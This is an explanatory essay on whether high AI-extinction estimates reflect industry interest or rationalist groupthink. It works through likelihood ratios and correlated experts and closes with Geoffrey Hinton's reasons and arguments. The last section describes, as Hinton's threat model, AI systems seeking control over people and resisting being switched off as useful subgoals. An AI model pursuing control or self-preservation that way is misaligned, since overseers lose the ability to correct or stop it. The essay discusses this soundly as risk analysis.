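# High AI-risk estimates from critics of the AI labs and from researchers outside the rationalist community

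## The two accusations and the people cited against them

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause human extinction, and many of them estimate the probability. An extinction estimate, known in slang as p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability a person gives that AI will kill everyone or cause some comparably permanent loss. An estimate means little unless it specifies the exact outcome and the time span. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the company Anthropic on keeping AI systems to the aims their makers intend, puts the chance of human extinction above 10 percent within a decade. Steven Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the blogger Scott Alexander has given figures between one in five and one in three. Alexander's figures have no date attached, so nobody can tell from the numbers whether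 he is more worried than Hubinger or only looking further ahead.

Most of these figures are based on the idea of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The fear is that such a system would act against people's wishes and that people could no longer correct or stop it, which researchers call loss of control. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for Prospect, Philip Ball traces the idea back through Stephen Hawking's warnings and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and finds it odd that a resignation in 2026 set off a panic.

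On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from a research job at Anthropic, writing that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly backed this up. By the next day, journalists were explaining to general readers how AI could cause extinction, as in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Their chief executives were also warning about AI. According to Joshua Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had earlier argued that regulation would hinder AI companies, took up the same theme.

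Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Two days after the resignation, Liz Hoffman and Goswami (2026), in *How do you price the end of the world?*, asked what the fear of extinction might add to the risk factors in the two offerings. Anthropic filed its papers on October 26. P.M. Carpenter (2026), in *AI’s exciting investment opportunity*, counted 420 pages, with the risk factors running from page 26 to page 120. American securities law requires companies to disclose their material risks, so the length of the list is poor evidence of salesmanship. In November the company raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amodei was reportedly going to sell about $250 million of shares. Grace Blakeley (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and the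 Danger to All of Us*, cited that figure and complained that everyone else would bear the risks.

People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe while selling stakes in AI companies invite suspicion, and critics have expressed it in two accusations. The industry-interest charge is that people make extinction warnings, or companies amplify them, because the warnings benefit AI companies. The groupthink charge is that high estimates spread through social conformity within one community, so the people who hold them did not reach them independently.

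### What the companies stand to gain

Critics mean at least three different things by the industry-interest charge. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes them and rejects each one. His distinctions are useful even to someone who thinks one version of the charge is right.

One version of the accusation is that warnings about AI's danger advertise its power. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." The reasoning is that AI is so expensive, and the profits so far off, that only an enormous promise can justify the spending, and few promises are larger than a machine that could end civilization. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour borrows the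 word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Paris Marx writes in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that the idea that humanity may have ten years left is "what some in the tech industry want us to believe".

This version predates the share offerings. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* collects earlier examples, including a Los Angeles Times column in which Brian Merchant wrote that OpenAI didn't need to worry about scaring off customers because it was selling fearsome power. The Techdirt piece also cites Joseph Bernstein's point that people who blamed targeted political advertising for Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 victory were unintentionally vouching for the effectiveness of Facebook's advertisements.

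An obvious objection to the advertising story is that other industries don't sell their products by warning that they are dangerous. To show how absurd the AI companies' behavior is, Cal Newport's *Dear AI Companies* imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper to say that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that nothing can be done while less careful carmakers exist. But catching fire makes a truck worse, whereas the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous (planning, persuasion, writing software) are the ones customers pay for. Investors don't seem to have been put off either. Emily Peck's *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) found the prospect of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". That fits the advertising story, but it would fit equally well if investors didn't believe the warnings.

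Another version of the charge is that talk of a distant catastrophe crowds out talk of what AI companies are doing now. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the industry with the American cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research to hold off regulation. The tobacco companies spread doubt about a harm that scientists had found, whereas AI companies, Kayser-Bril argues, flood the debate with harms that might come later. Marx's essay also belongs here, because it ran under a summary that identified the environmental damage companies do as the greater threat. Whether the distraction works depends on newspapers and legislatures, not on the sincerity of any one person who warns.

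According to Alexander, the most popular version is that if AI is too dangerous for ordinary firms, governments may let only a few large, well-connected companies build it. Economists call this regulatory capture. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is already making the industry more consolidated and less transparent. His claim could be true even if nobody planned these effects.

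Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made the best-known accusation about motive. In a CBS interview that Hong reported, Huang said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, that the warnings made no sense coming from the people who were giving them, and therefore that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Huang admitted not knowing what the reasons were, but advised people to "read between the lines" and said AI leaders were "not asking for more laws" but wanted relief from existing ones. This is almost the reverse of the capture story, in which big companies want new rules because rivals can't meet them. A company could want both new rules for others and exemptions for itself, but the two accounts imply different lobbying.

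Huang also has a financial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that most of the AI industry runs on, AI demand has made it the most valuable company in the world, and a slowdown would cost it dearly. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated have been promoting the idea that the warnings are a "psyop". None of this makes Huang wrong, but a reader who discounts Amodei's alarm because of Anthropic's share price has to discount Huang's estimate of zero for the same reason, and then has to look for people with no financial stake in either outcome.

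### One community's opinion

The groupthink charge targets the rationalist community, a network strongest around San Francisco that grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason better by correcting for common human errors in thinking. In *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, Ian Leslie (2025), who admires a good deal about the rationalists, writes that they think one must follow an argument to its conclusion, however uncomfortable, and that many of them believe humanity may be on the brink of extinction. He calls effective altruism the community's "sibling". That movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it is a major source of money for AI safety work, above all through the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

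David Karpf, a scholar of political communication, makes one of the strongest versions of the charge in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). Karpf writes that practically everyone in AI safety is also a rationalist, and that "They have all talked themselves into the same extreme belief structures and conclusions." Their careers, fortunes and love affairs, Karpf says, are tied to the same community. Karpf calls them "ideologues" with almost unlimited resources, whom the public should not mistake for impartial scientific experts, and compares the community's place in Silicon Valley to Scientology's in Hollywood. The argument doesn't depend on that comparison. It needs only two premises, that the people giving high estimates learned their reasons from one another, and that disagreeing would lose them friends or work. If both are true, the hundredth person to estimate the risk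 at "one in ten" adds very little evidence to what the first provided.

The software engineer Ian Duncan reaches a similar conclusion from the community's history in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), under the heading "Who checks the checkers". According to the editors' summary in Huxiu's Chinese translation, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), Coxon may well be sincere, but the people who evaluate AI risk and the people they evaluate belong to the same circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with no procedure for recusal when interests conflict. The summary proposes compulsory declarations of interest, outside supervision and independent replication of results. Someone who believes the risk is high could accept all three. In this form, Duncan's complaint is about who judges the danger, and it would apply equally to a community whose members all agreed that AI was safe.

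The groupthink charge, that the people warning about AI believe their own warnings far too easily, is hard to reconcile with the crudest form of the industry-interest charge, that they don't believe them. The better critics have seen this and dropped the accusation of lying. Karpf first concedes that the warnings are more than marketing and that the researchers mean them, then adds that another round of hype is a by-product. Seymour, in Jacobin, doesn't doubt Coxon's or Hubinger's good faith either.

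### Alexander's reply

On October 15, 2026, Alexander published a three-part reply to the industry-interest charge. Alexander first argues that experts with no tie to the big companies are as worried as those inside them, citing a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning; and people who left the labs to warn about AI risk. If money caused the worry, the people being paid should be more worried than everyone else, and Alexander says they aren't. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

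In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he was working outside the technology industry, Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Alexander links to a 62-page record of the conversation. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei talked on a podcast about getting rival developers to cooperate on safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly responded to a similar proposal by asking how it would help the company raise money. Finally, Alexander argues that these corporate plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb".

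The argument from dates is the strongest of the three, because nobody in 2013 could have been protecting the share price of a company that did not exist. But Yudkowsky also took part in that 2013 conversation, which was about the strategy of his own institute. The document is the best evidence that Amodei was not inventing a sales pitch, but it also shows that he was talking with rationalists thirteen years ago, as someone who believes the groupthink charge would expect.

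Alexander makes a slip in the argument from outsiders when he writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, a few lines after saying that Hinton quit a job at Google. Anyone who claims that a plot would be dumb also has to account for the calm investors Peck describes.

Alexander is also a prominent member of the accused community. He writes the blogs *Slate Star Codex* and *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario with one ending in which AI exterminates humanity. He is not neutral about the labs either. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) reports that Alexander opposes the idea that worried employees should quit at once and tell the world why. He would rather keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum,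 rejects that plan, although he has counted Alexander among his heroes since his teens. People in and around this community therefore do disagree in public, but this disagreement is about how to respond to the danger, not how large it is.

### Where a warning comes from and who profits by it

The industry-interest charge combines two claims. The first is that people warn of extinction because AI companies benefit from the warnings. The second is that AI companies benefit from the warnings, whoever first gave them and for whatever reason. Serazio, who calls the warnings part of the sale, "intentional or not", makes only the second claim.

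Suppose a retired professor with no shares in any AI company warns in good faith that the next generation of models could kill everyone. This would refute the idea that companies made the warning up. But a salesman could still quote the professor to a client, or a lobbyist could quote the professor to a senator, and the professor's independence would make the quotation more useful to them. Finding out whether companies exploit the warning requires looking at their lobbying, advertising and investors. The answer would still not settle whether the warning is true, because companies can profit from a true warning.

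Ball argues that the technology companies spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and did it so well that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". An employee's sincere fear doesn't refute this version of the claim about origin. Refuting it would take someone who came to the same fear without absorbing it from the industry.

This is why the same few names come up in arguments about the two charges. Besides Hinton, they include Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in May that Bengio says companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),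 the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, opposes what the frontier labs are doing. Some, but not all, of the employees who resigned have long ties to the rationalists. In the table, "could" means that the person's position makes an answer possible, though money or personal contacts may still weaken it.

| Who | Industry-interest charge, as a claim about origin | Groupthink charge |
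|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Could answer, having left Google | Could answer |
| Yoshua Bengio | Could answer | Could answer |
| Stuart Russell | Could answer | Could answer |
| MIRI | Could answer, as an opponent of the labs | Cannot answer: the community formed around its founder |
| Resigned employees | Could answer, above all those who gave up shares | Only those who came from outside the community could answer |

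## When a warning counts as independent evidence

A warning about AI is evidence of danger only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it without the danger. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence by dividing its probability if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that AI poses a serious risk of human extinction, where "serious" might mean more than one chance in ten this century. Suppose a critic of the AI companies, with no money at stake, would warn with probability 0.30 if the risk is serious and 0.05 if it isn't. The ratio is 0.30/0.05, or 6. An executive whose company gains from alarm might warn with probability 0.50 if the risk is serious and 0.30 if it isn't, which gives a ratio of about 1.7. These probabilities are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured anything like them.

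Multiplying a reader's initial odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. A reader who initially gives the claim a probability of 20 percent has odds of 1 to 4. The critic's warning raises those odds to 6 to 4, or a probability of 60 percent. From the same starting point, the executive's warning would raise the probability only to 29 percent.

The executive in this example warns more often than the critic, whether or not there is any danger, so the executive's warning is weaker evidence. The industry-interest charge concerns the second probability, the chance of a warning when there is no danger. It claims that people with something to sell would talk about extinction anyway. In the extreme case the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and the listener should ignore the warning. The warning would be a sign of safety only if executives were more likely to warn when AI is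 harmless than when it is dangerous. That might be true of a company that played down real dangers, as the cigarette makers did. But this is a much stronger accusation than "they profit from it", and it needs its own evidence.

The critic's silence is also evidence, because the critic stays silent with probability 0.70 if the risk is serious and 0.95 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 0.74. So readers should lower their estimate a little for each well-informed person who looks into the risk and doesn't warn about it.

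A speaker with no stake in the matter can also have a ratio of 1, if they can't tell a serious risk from an imaginary one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, and suggests that the best evidence may be their past record. Laypeople today can't check a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. An astronomer who keeps getting such forecasts right earns trust for the next one. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction, so forecasters can build a record only on nearer questions, such as how fast AI will improve. They could be right about all of those and still be wrong about extinction.

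### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A statement against interest is a claim that the speaker loses money, standing or comfort by making. Among employees who would have to give up a fortune in shares to speak freely, perhaps one in ten would do so if the risk were serious, and one in a hundred if it weren't. These numbers are invented, like the others, but they give a ratio of 10, higher than the critic's, even though nine employees in ten keep quiet about a real danger. The prospect of losing the shares discourages warnings in both cases, but it should discourage them most among people who have little to warn about.

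Goldman cites a 1999 Journal of the American Medical Association study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with nonprofit sponsors, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Goldman argues that interests can distort the opinions of even sincere experts. The figures also suggest that a company-sponsored report criticizing the company's drug deserves a close reading, because such reports are rare. But they don't provide a likelihood ratio, because the two groups of sponsors may have tested different drugs, and companies may avoid paying for studies of drugs they expect to do badly.

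It is also hard to measure how much someone gives up by issuing a warning. Somebody who leaves an AI lab to do so loses a salary but may gain an audience, a post at an institute and the admiration of friends who were already worried. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole discipline or research group matters more than one person's financial interest, because outsiders have trouble seeing it. Members of a field may, for example, habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding. A researcher whose institute exists to study AI risk therefore has an interest in the risk being taken seriously, even without owning shares in Anthropic.

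Sacrifice is weak evidence against the groupthink charge. It suggests that the speaker is sincere, which people who make the better versions of the charge already accept, but people have also given up fortunes for false beliefs. The charge depends on how the speaker came to hold the belief.

### What a second voice adds

Suppose four critics issue warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, and each reached their view independently. The ratios multiply to 1,296 (6 × 6 × 6 × 6), so the reader who began at 20 percent should now be above 99 percent. If three of the four are only repeating the other one, the combined ratio is still 6 and the reader should stop at 60 percent.

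Critics warn "separately", in the sense used here, if their warnings are conditionally independent. This means that, given whether the risk is serious, learning that one critic warned doesn't change the probability that another will. Such critics can still agree more often than chance, and good judges often do agree, because they are responding to the same facts.

Goldman works out what happens between the two extremes. Call the experts X and Y. The likelihood ratio for both of them believing a claim is X's own ratio multiplied by a second one, which measures what Y adds:

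P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

A guru's slavish follower believes whatever the guru believes, so both probabilities are 1 and the second ratio is also 1. The second ratio is still 1 if Y adopts X's opinions only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, but does so equally often whether they are true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y agrees 80 percent of the time when X is right and 40 percent when X is wrong, the second ratio is 2. If X is a critic like the one above, the pair's combined ratio is then 12, compared with 36 for two independent critics. Karpf's complaint about the rationalists is in effect that the second ratio is close to 1 in their community.

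Y can know X's views and still pass this test. Goldman describes two ways to do this. Y may bypass X altogether, as a second eyewitness does, or Y may listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and find that they fail. So a computer scientist who first met the argument for extinction in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may still add evidence, depending on whether they would have noticed if Bostrom was wrong.

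Other philosophers think Goldman is too hard on followers. David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* (2006) that the principle behind the guru example isn't true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster whom sensible people trust. These people may know no meteorology and still be good at picking meteorologists, so a newcomer who sees them relying on the forecaster learns something about the forecaster. Jennifer Lackey makes a similar objection, arguing that what matters is whether people rely on their source critically, by checking the answer or at least finding out whether the source is reliable.

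Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, defends the older view with a story about a logic exam in which Chad copies from Beth. Chad's agreement adds evidence unless an onlooker could have been certain in advance that his answer would match Beth's. It adds none if he checks every answer he copies but never changes one, and some if he has an even chance of catching a mistake. Suppose Beth answers five out of six true-or-false questions correctly. An onlooker with no prior opinion should give odds of 5 to 1 that her answer to a given question is correct. If Chad catches half her mistakes and never changes a right answer, his agreement raises the odds to 10 to 1. Agreement from an equally good student who worked alone would instead raise them to 25 to 1.

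Barnett accepts that Chad's good opinion of Beth is evidence, but says that Chad's copying adds no more. His opinion would have been worth just as much if he had been ill on the day of the exam.

This seems the most useful way to settle the dispute, because it gives readers something to look for. If someone has examined ten alarming arguments from the same circle and rejected six, their acceptance of the other four is some evidence that those are sound. Someone who has never been known to reject one may be checking very carefully, but outsiders can't tell. Coady's point still holds in a limited form, since a respected scientist's endorsement is a reason to take an unknown writer more seriously. But people can copy each other's choice of experts as easily as they copy beliefs, and in a close-knit community they may well do so.

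### Averaging judges who make the same mistakes

A different calculation applies when several people give numerical estimates and a reader wants to average them. Suppose n judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they err in step. The effective number of judges is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

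The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure how widely estimates scatter. The average of m independent estimates has 1/m of the variance of a single estimate. If the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of that variance. Setting the two fractions equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Four judges count as about 1.4 independent judges if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.6, and as 2.5 if ρ is 0.2. At a correlation of 0.6, a hundred judges count as about 1.7, so the extra ninety-six add roughly a quarter of one independent judge. No panel can count as more than 1/ρ independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

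Experts' judgments can be correlated even if the experts don't know each other. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, mathematically modeled the correlation between two experts and found that overlap in the information they rely on plays a central part. Experts also tend to have similar training. In a more extreme example from Barnett, millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90 percent of the time. If none of them ever misapplies it, their unanimous verdict is still only 90 percent reliable, even if they all discovered the method separately. AI researchers on different continents who all extend the same trend line would be in much the same position.

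Broomell and Budescu give an example of how large the correlation can be in practice. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. They all had the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. That figure shouldn't be used directly in the formula, because it is the correlation between forecasts rather than between errors. Some of the agreement must have come from real changes in sales, which any competent forecaster would follow.

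Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured errors directly in nine AI models from seven model families. Each model answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli scored the answers against the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas equally accurate independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for independent judges. Human scientists may be less alike than language models, so the 0.39 figure doesn't carry over to them, but the gap between 91 and 99.99 percent shows how misleading unanimity can be.

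Nobody can do the same measurement for the people who warn about extinction, because it takes many questions with known answers, and here there is only one question, with no answer yet. The values of 0.6 and 0.2 above are therefore only illustrations. Close agreement among the estimates also doesn't mean they are about right. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analyzed expert forecasts alongside the actual outcomes and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

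Raising 6 to the power of 1.4 doesn't give the likelihood ratio for four correlated critics, because the two calculations measure different things. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the amount by which a reader should change their mind about a claim, given that certain people warned about it. The effective number is a measure of how precise the average of several numerical estimates is. If four judges have a correlation of 0.6, the typical error of their average is only 16 percent smaller than one judge's, whereas four independent judges would halve it. But the likelihood ratio depends on how often all four would warn about an imaginary danger, which ρ doesn't determine. The formula for the effective number also assumes that the judges have no shared lean in one direction. If they all overestimate the risk, their average will be too high however many of them there are.

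### How the witnesses were chosen

The strength of the evidence also depends on how a writer chooses whose warnings to cite. Suppose a field has a hundred eminent people, each of whom, like the critic above, would warn with probability 0.05 if the risk weren't serious and 0.30 if it were. Even if the risk weren't serious, about five of them would warn. If a writer searches the field for four worried people, the chance of finding at least four is 74 percent if the risk isn't serious and almost 100 percent if it is, so finding them has a likelihood ratio of about 1.35. If the writer had named four people before knowing their opinions, and all four had turned out to be worried, the ratio would have been 1,296. In a field of a thousand people, the writer would almost certainly find four worried ones in either case, so finding them would provide essentially no evidence.

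This calculation assumes that the hundred people made up their minds independently, so it isolates the effect of choosing whom to list. Barnett developed the test of predictability for people who copy or share a method, but it applies here too. An audience promised a list of worried scientists knows what each one will say, and the same is true of a list of scientists who think the worry is nonsense.

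The best remedy is a base rate, the proportion of the whole field that is worried, which surveys of AI researchers are meant to measure. Thirty worried people in a hundred would mean something very different from five. Another remedy is to fix a rule for whom to count before looking at anyone's opinion. "Everyone who won the 2018 Turing Award" picks out Hinton and Bengio, who warn about AI risk, and LeCun, who doesn't. If LeCun's dissent counts only as silence, the invented ratios give 6 × 6 × 0.74, or about 27. That is too high, because LeCun openly disagrees and because three people who shared a prize for work on deep learning are unlikely to be independent. The choice of rule may also be biased, since a writer could have picked this prize and year over others because of the winners' views.

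One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that only people with shares in AI companies warn about extinction, even if it was hand-picked. Much of the public argument over whether industry interests drive these warnings relies on such counterexamples. But a few of them are not enough to show that the worry is common among experts, or that it is correct.

### Four questions to ask of each voice

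The same questions apply to a Turing Award winner and to a junior engineer who has just resigned. The first question is mostly relevant to the charge that warnings serve the industry's interests, and the next two to the charge of groupthink. The last affects how much anyone can conclude from the list as a whole.

1. What does this person gain or lose by warning? The right comparison is with what they would have had by keeping quiet or by reassuring people, and it includes the respect of friends and colleagues as well as money.
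2. Where did the idea come from? Dates help. If someone was on record as worried before they joined a lab or met any rationalists, they didn't pick up the worry there, though they may have read the same books.
3. Do they have reasons of their own? Good signs are a step in the argument that they added themselves, or a popular claim that they examined and threw out.
4. How did they come to be on the list? It is worth asking whether anyone would be quoting them if they had said the opposite.

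## Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and his estimates

On May 1, 2023, The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, had left Google. He had spent about fifty years working on neural networks, programs loosely modeled on the brain that learn from examples. For much of that time, most AI researchers thought they were a dead end. The work earned him a share of the 2018 Turing Award and, in 2024, a Nobel Prize in physics. When he left Google, he thought the technology might wipe out humanity, and many reports said he had quit to warn the world.

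Hinton himself gave more than one reason for leaving. He wrote on Twitter that day that he had left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without having to consider the effect on Google, and that "Google has acted very responsibly", as CNN reported. In *The godfather of AI*, an interview for The Spectator held minutes after the news broke, he gave Lazarus (2023) three reasons. At 75, he was finding technical work harder. He wanted to praise Google, and thought the praise would be more credible from outside. He also said that although Google didn't tell him what to say, "there's inevitable self-censorship if you work for an organisation".

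By September 2025, Hinton was explaining his departure from Google differently. Ma (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* that he told the Financial Times he had left because he was 75, could no longer program as well as before and had a lot of Netflix to catch up on. He then thought, "since I am leaving anyway, I could talk about the risks".

These versions agree on most of the facts but differ on which motive came first. One reason to believe the later version is that Hinton gives up credit in it for a sacrifice people already admired. If it is right, he would have retired at about that time whether or not AI was dangerous, so his resignation is almost no evidence of danger. The resignation still matters because he no longer had an employer to protect when he spoke.

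Hinton's praise for Google doesn't fit well with the picture of him as a whistleblower. He told Lazarus that Google had built chatbots long before and responsibly kept them back, until OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft left it "no choice". He probably wouldn't have volunteered this if he held a grudge. But the account is also very favorable to Google, where he had just spent ten years, so he may have been biased toward the company.

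Hinton has since become more critical of the industry. In June 2025, he told Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that Altman once spoke openly of AI killing everyone and now plays down the danger. In The Singju Post's (2025) transcript, Hinton attributes the change to money, then corrects himself and says it is a mixture of money and power. Ma writes that in August 2025 Hinton said AI companies care more about short-term profits than long-term consequences. He is friendlier to Anthropic. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that Hinton is pleased the company warns about its own technology.

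### What leaving cost

Google hired Hinton in 2013 by buying DNNresearch, a company he had built with two of his students, for $44 million (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) reports that the students insisted on Hinton taking 40 percent, or about $17.6 million, instead of an equal third. He became a vice president and engineering fellow (*Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*), and CNN described the job as part-time. When he left in 2023, he gave up a part-time salary at an age when most people have stopped working, a decade after the sale had made him rich. He therefore took a much smaller financial risk than an employee who gives up unvested shares in order to speak.

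Hinton may still have a financial interest in Google through shares, but he hasn't said in these interviews whether he kept or sold any. He told Bartlett that his savings are in shares, spread across three Canadian banks in case a cyberattack brings one down, but he named no companies. Even a large holding in Google would be hard to interpret, because his warnings could work against his interest as a shareholder by leading to strict regulation, or serve it by advertising the product, as people who make the industry-interest charge argue.

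Hinton may have given up more comfort than money. He had spent his career arguing that neural networks would work, so he had good reason to prefer the conclusion that they would be harmless. He told Bartlett that the danger "sort of takes the edge off" his life's work. It is unclear how much he minds. Prakash reported that he regretted the work, but he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets." Vanity could also bias him in the opposite direction, because saying that his invention could end the world makes it seem important.

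### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton was late to worry about extinction from AI. In a 2021 speech to graduates in Mumbai, quoted by CNN, he called autonomous weapons a much more immediate worry than robots taking over, "which I think is a very long way off". He told Bartlett that other people had recognized the danger twenty years before he did. He told Lazarus that he was shaken by PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that biological intelligence was better than digital intelligence, but he began to suspect that the reverse might be true.

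The technical reason he gives starts from how a neural network stores knowledge. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, or weight, which is just a number. Training consists of nudging the weights so that the network does better at its task. Because the weights are numbers, engineers can run many identical copies of a network on separate computers and give each copy different data. Each copy works out how its own data would change the weights. The engineers then average those changes and apply the result to every copy:

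new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here n is the number of copies, and each Δ is the full list of changes that one copy computed. Every copy now benefits from all n sets of data, though it processed only one. With a hundred billion weights, the copies exchange a hundred billion numbers at every such step.

People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so the strengths of one person's connections would be useless in another's head. In Hinton's simplified account, a speaker produces a sentence and the listener's brain adjusts its connections so that it would have been more likely to predict the words. A listener who hears "fish and" learns almost nothing if the next word is "chips" but a good deal if it is "cucumber". Very little information passes between people this way. Fortune (2024) quotes Hinton's example of a person who has learned a lot of quantum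 mechanics and faces "a long, painful process" in passing it on to somebody else.

Hinton concludes that a digital system can gather far more experience than any person, much as a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would have seen dozens with a condition most doctors never meet. He also concludes that such a system is in a sense immortal, because anyone who has saved its weights can load them onto new hardware after the old machine is destroyed.

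Companies train large models in roughly this way, so the mechanism is not in dispute. But Hinton's slogan that whenever one model learns something "all the others know it" is too broad. It applies only to copies of one model whose makers merge the changes, so Google's models don't learn what OpenAI's have learned.

A more serious objection is that thousands of copies learning from text that people wrote may not reason better than the best humans, even though pooling what they learn should produce a system that knows more than any person. Hinton conceded to Bartlett that training on human data might somehow stop AI from becoming much smarter than humans. By June 2026 he was more confident. Fortune (2026) reported his view that models can get much smarter without much more data, and his prediction that nobody will ever beat them at chess or Go again. The best programs for those games surpassed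 human players by playing against themselves, so they weren't limited by human data. But the rules of chess and Go settle who won, and the same method is harder to use where answers can't be checked automatically.

Even if Hinton is right on this point, he has shown only that AI could become more capable than people. He needs another argument to show that it would harm them.

Hinton's weight-sharing argument is the most useful part of his testimony for judging the groupthink charge. It differs from the standard rationalist case and comes from his own specialty. He helped develop knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, much as a pupil learns from a teacher's sentences, so he was well placed to judge how much slower that is than copying weights. He had also gone years without taking up the fear of extinction, and did so only when something in his own field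 changed his mind. Someone who simply absorbs the views around him would be unlikely to come to it that way. The industry is harder to rule out as an influence, because he worked at Google and the model that shocked him was Google's.

### Control as a useful subgoal

Hinton's explanation of why a capable system might turn on people starts with subgoals, the intermediate aims a system adopts to reach the goal it has been given. Someone who wants to get to Europe adopts the subgoal of getting to an airport. Developers will let AI systems form subgoals because this makes the systems more useful. But some subgoals, such as having more control, help with almost any goal. In a talk after he left Google, Hinton said an AI will "very quickly realize that getting more control is a very good subgoal", MIT Sloan reported. He gave Lazarus the example of a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon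 so that his mother will pick it up. The baby is learning to control her, which will help him get everything else he wants.

Staying in operation is another such subgoal, since a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off. So a system could pursue these subgoals even if it hated no one and its makers hadn't given it a wicked goal.

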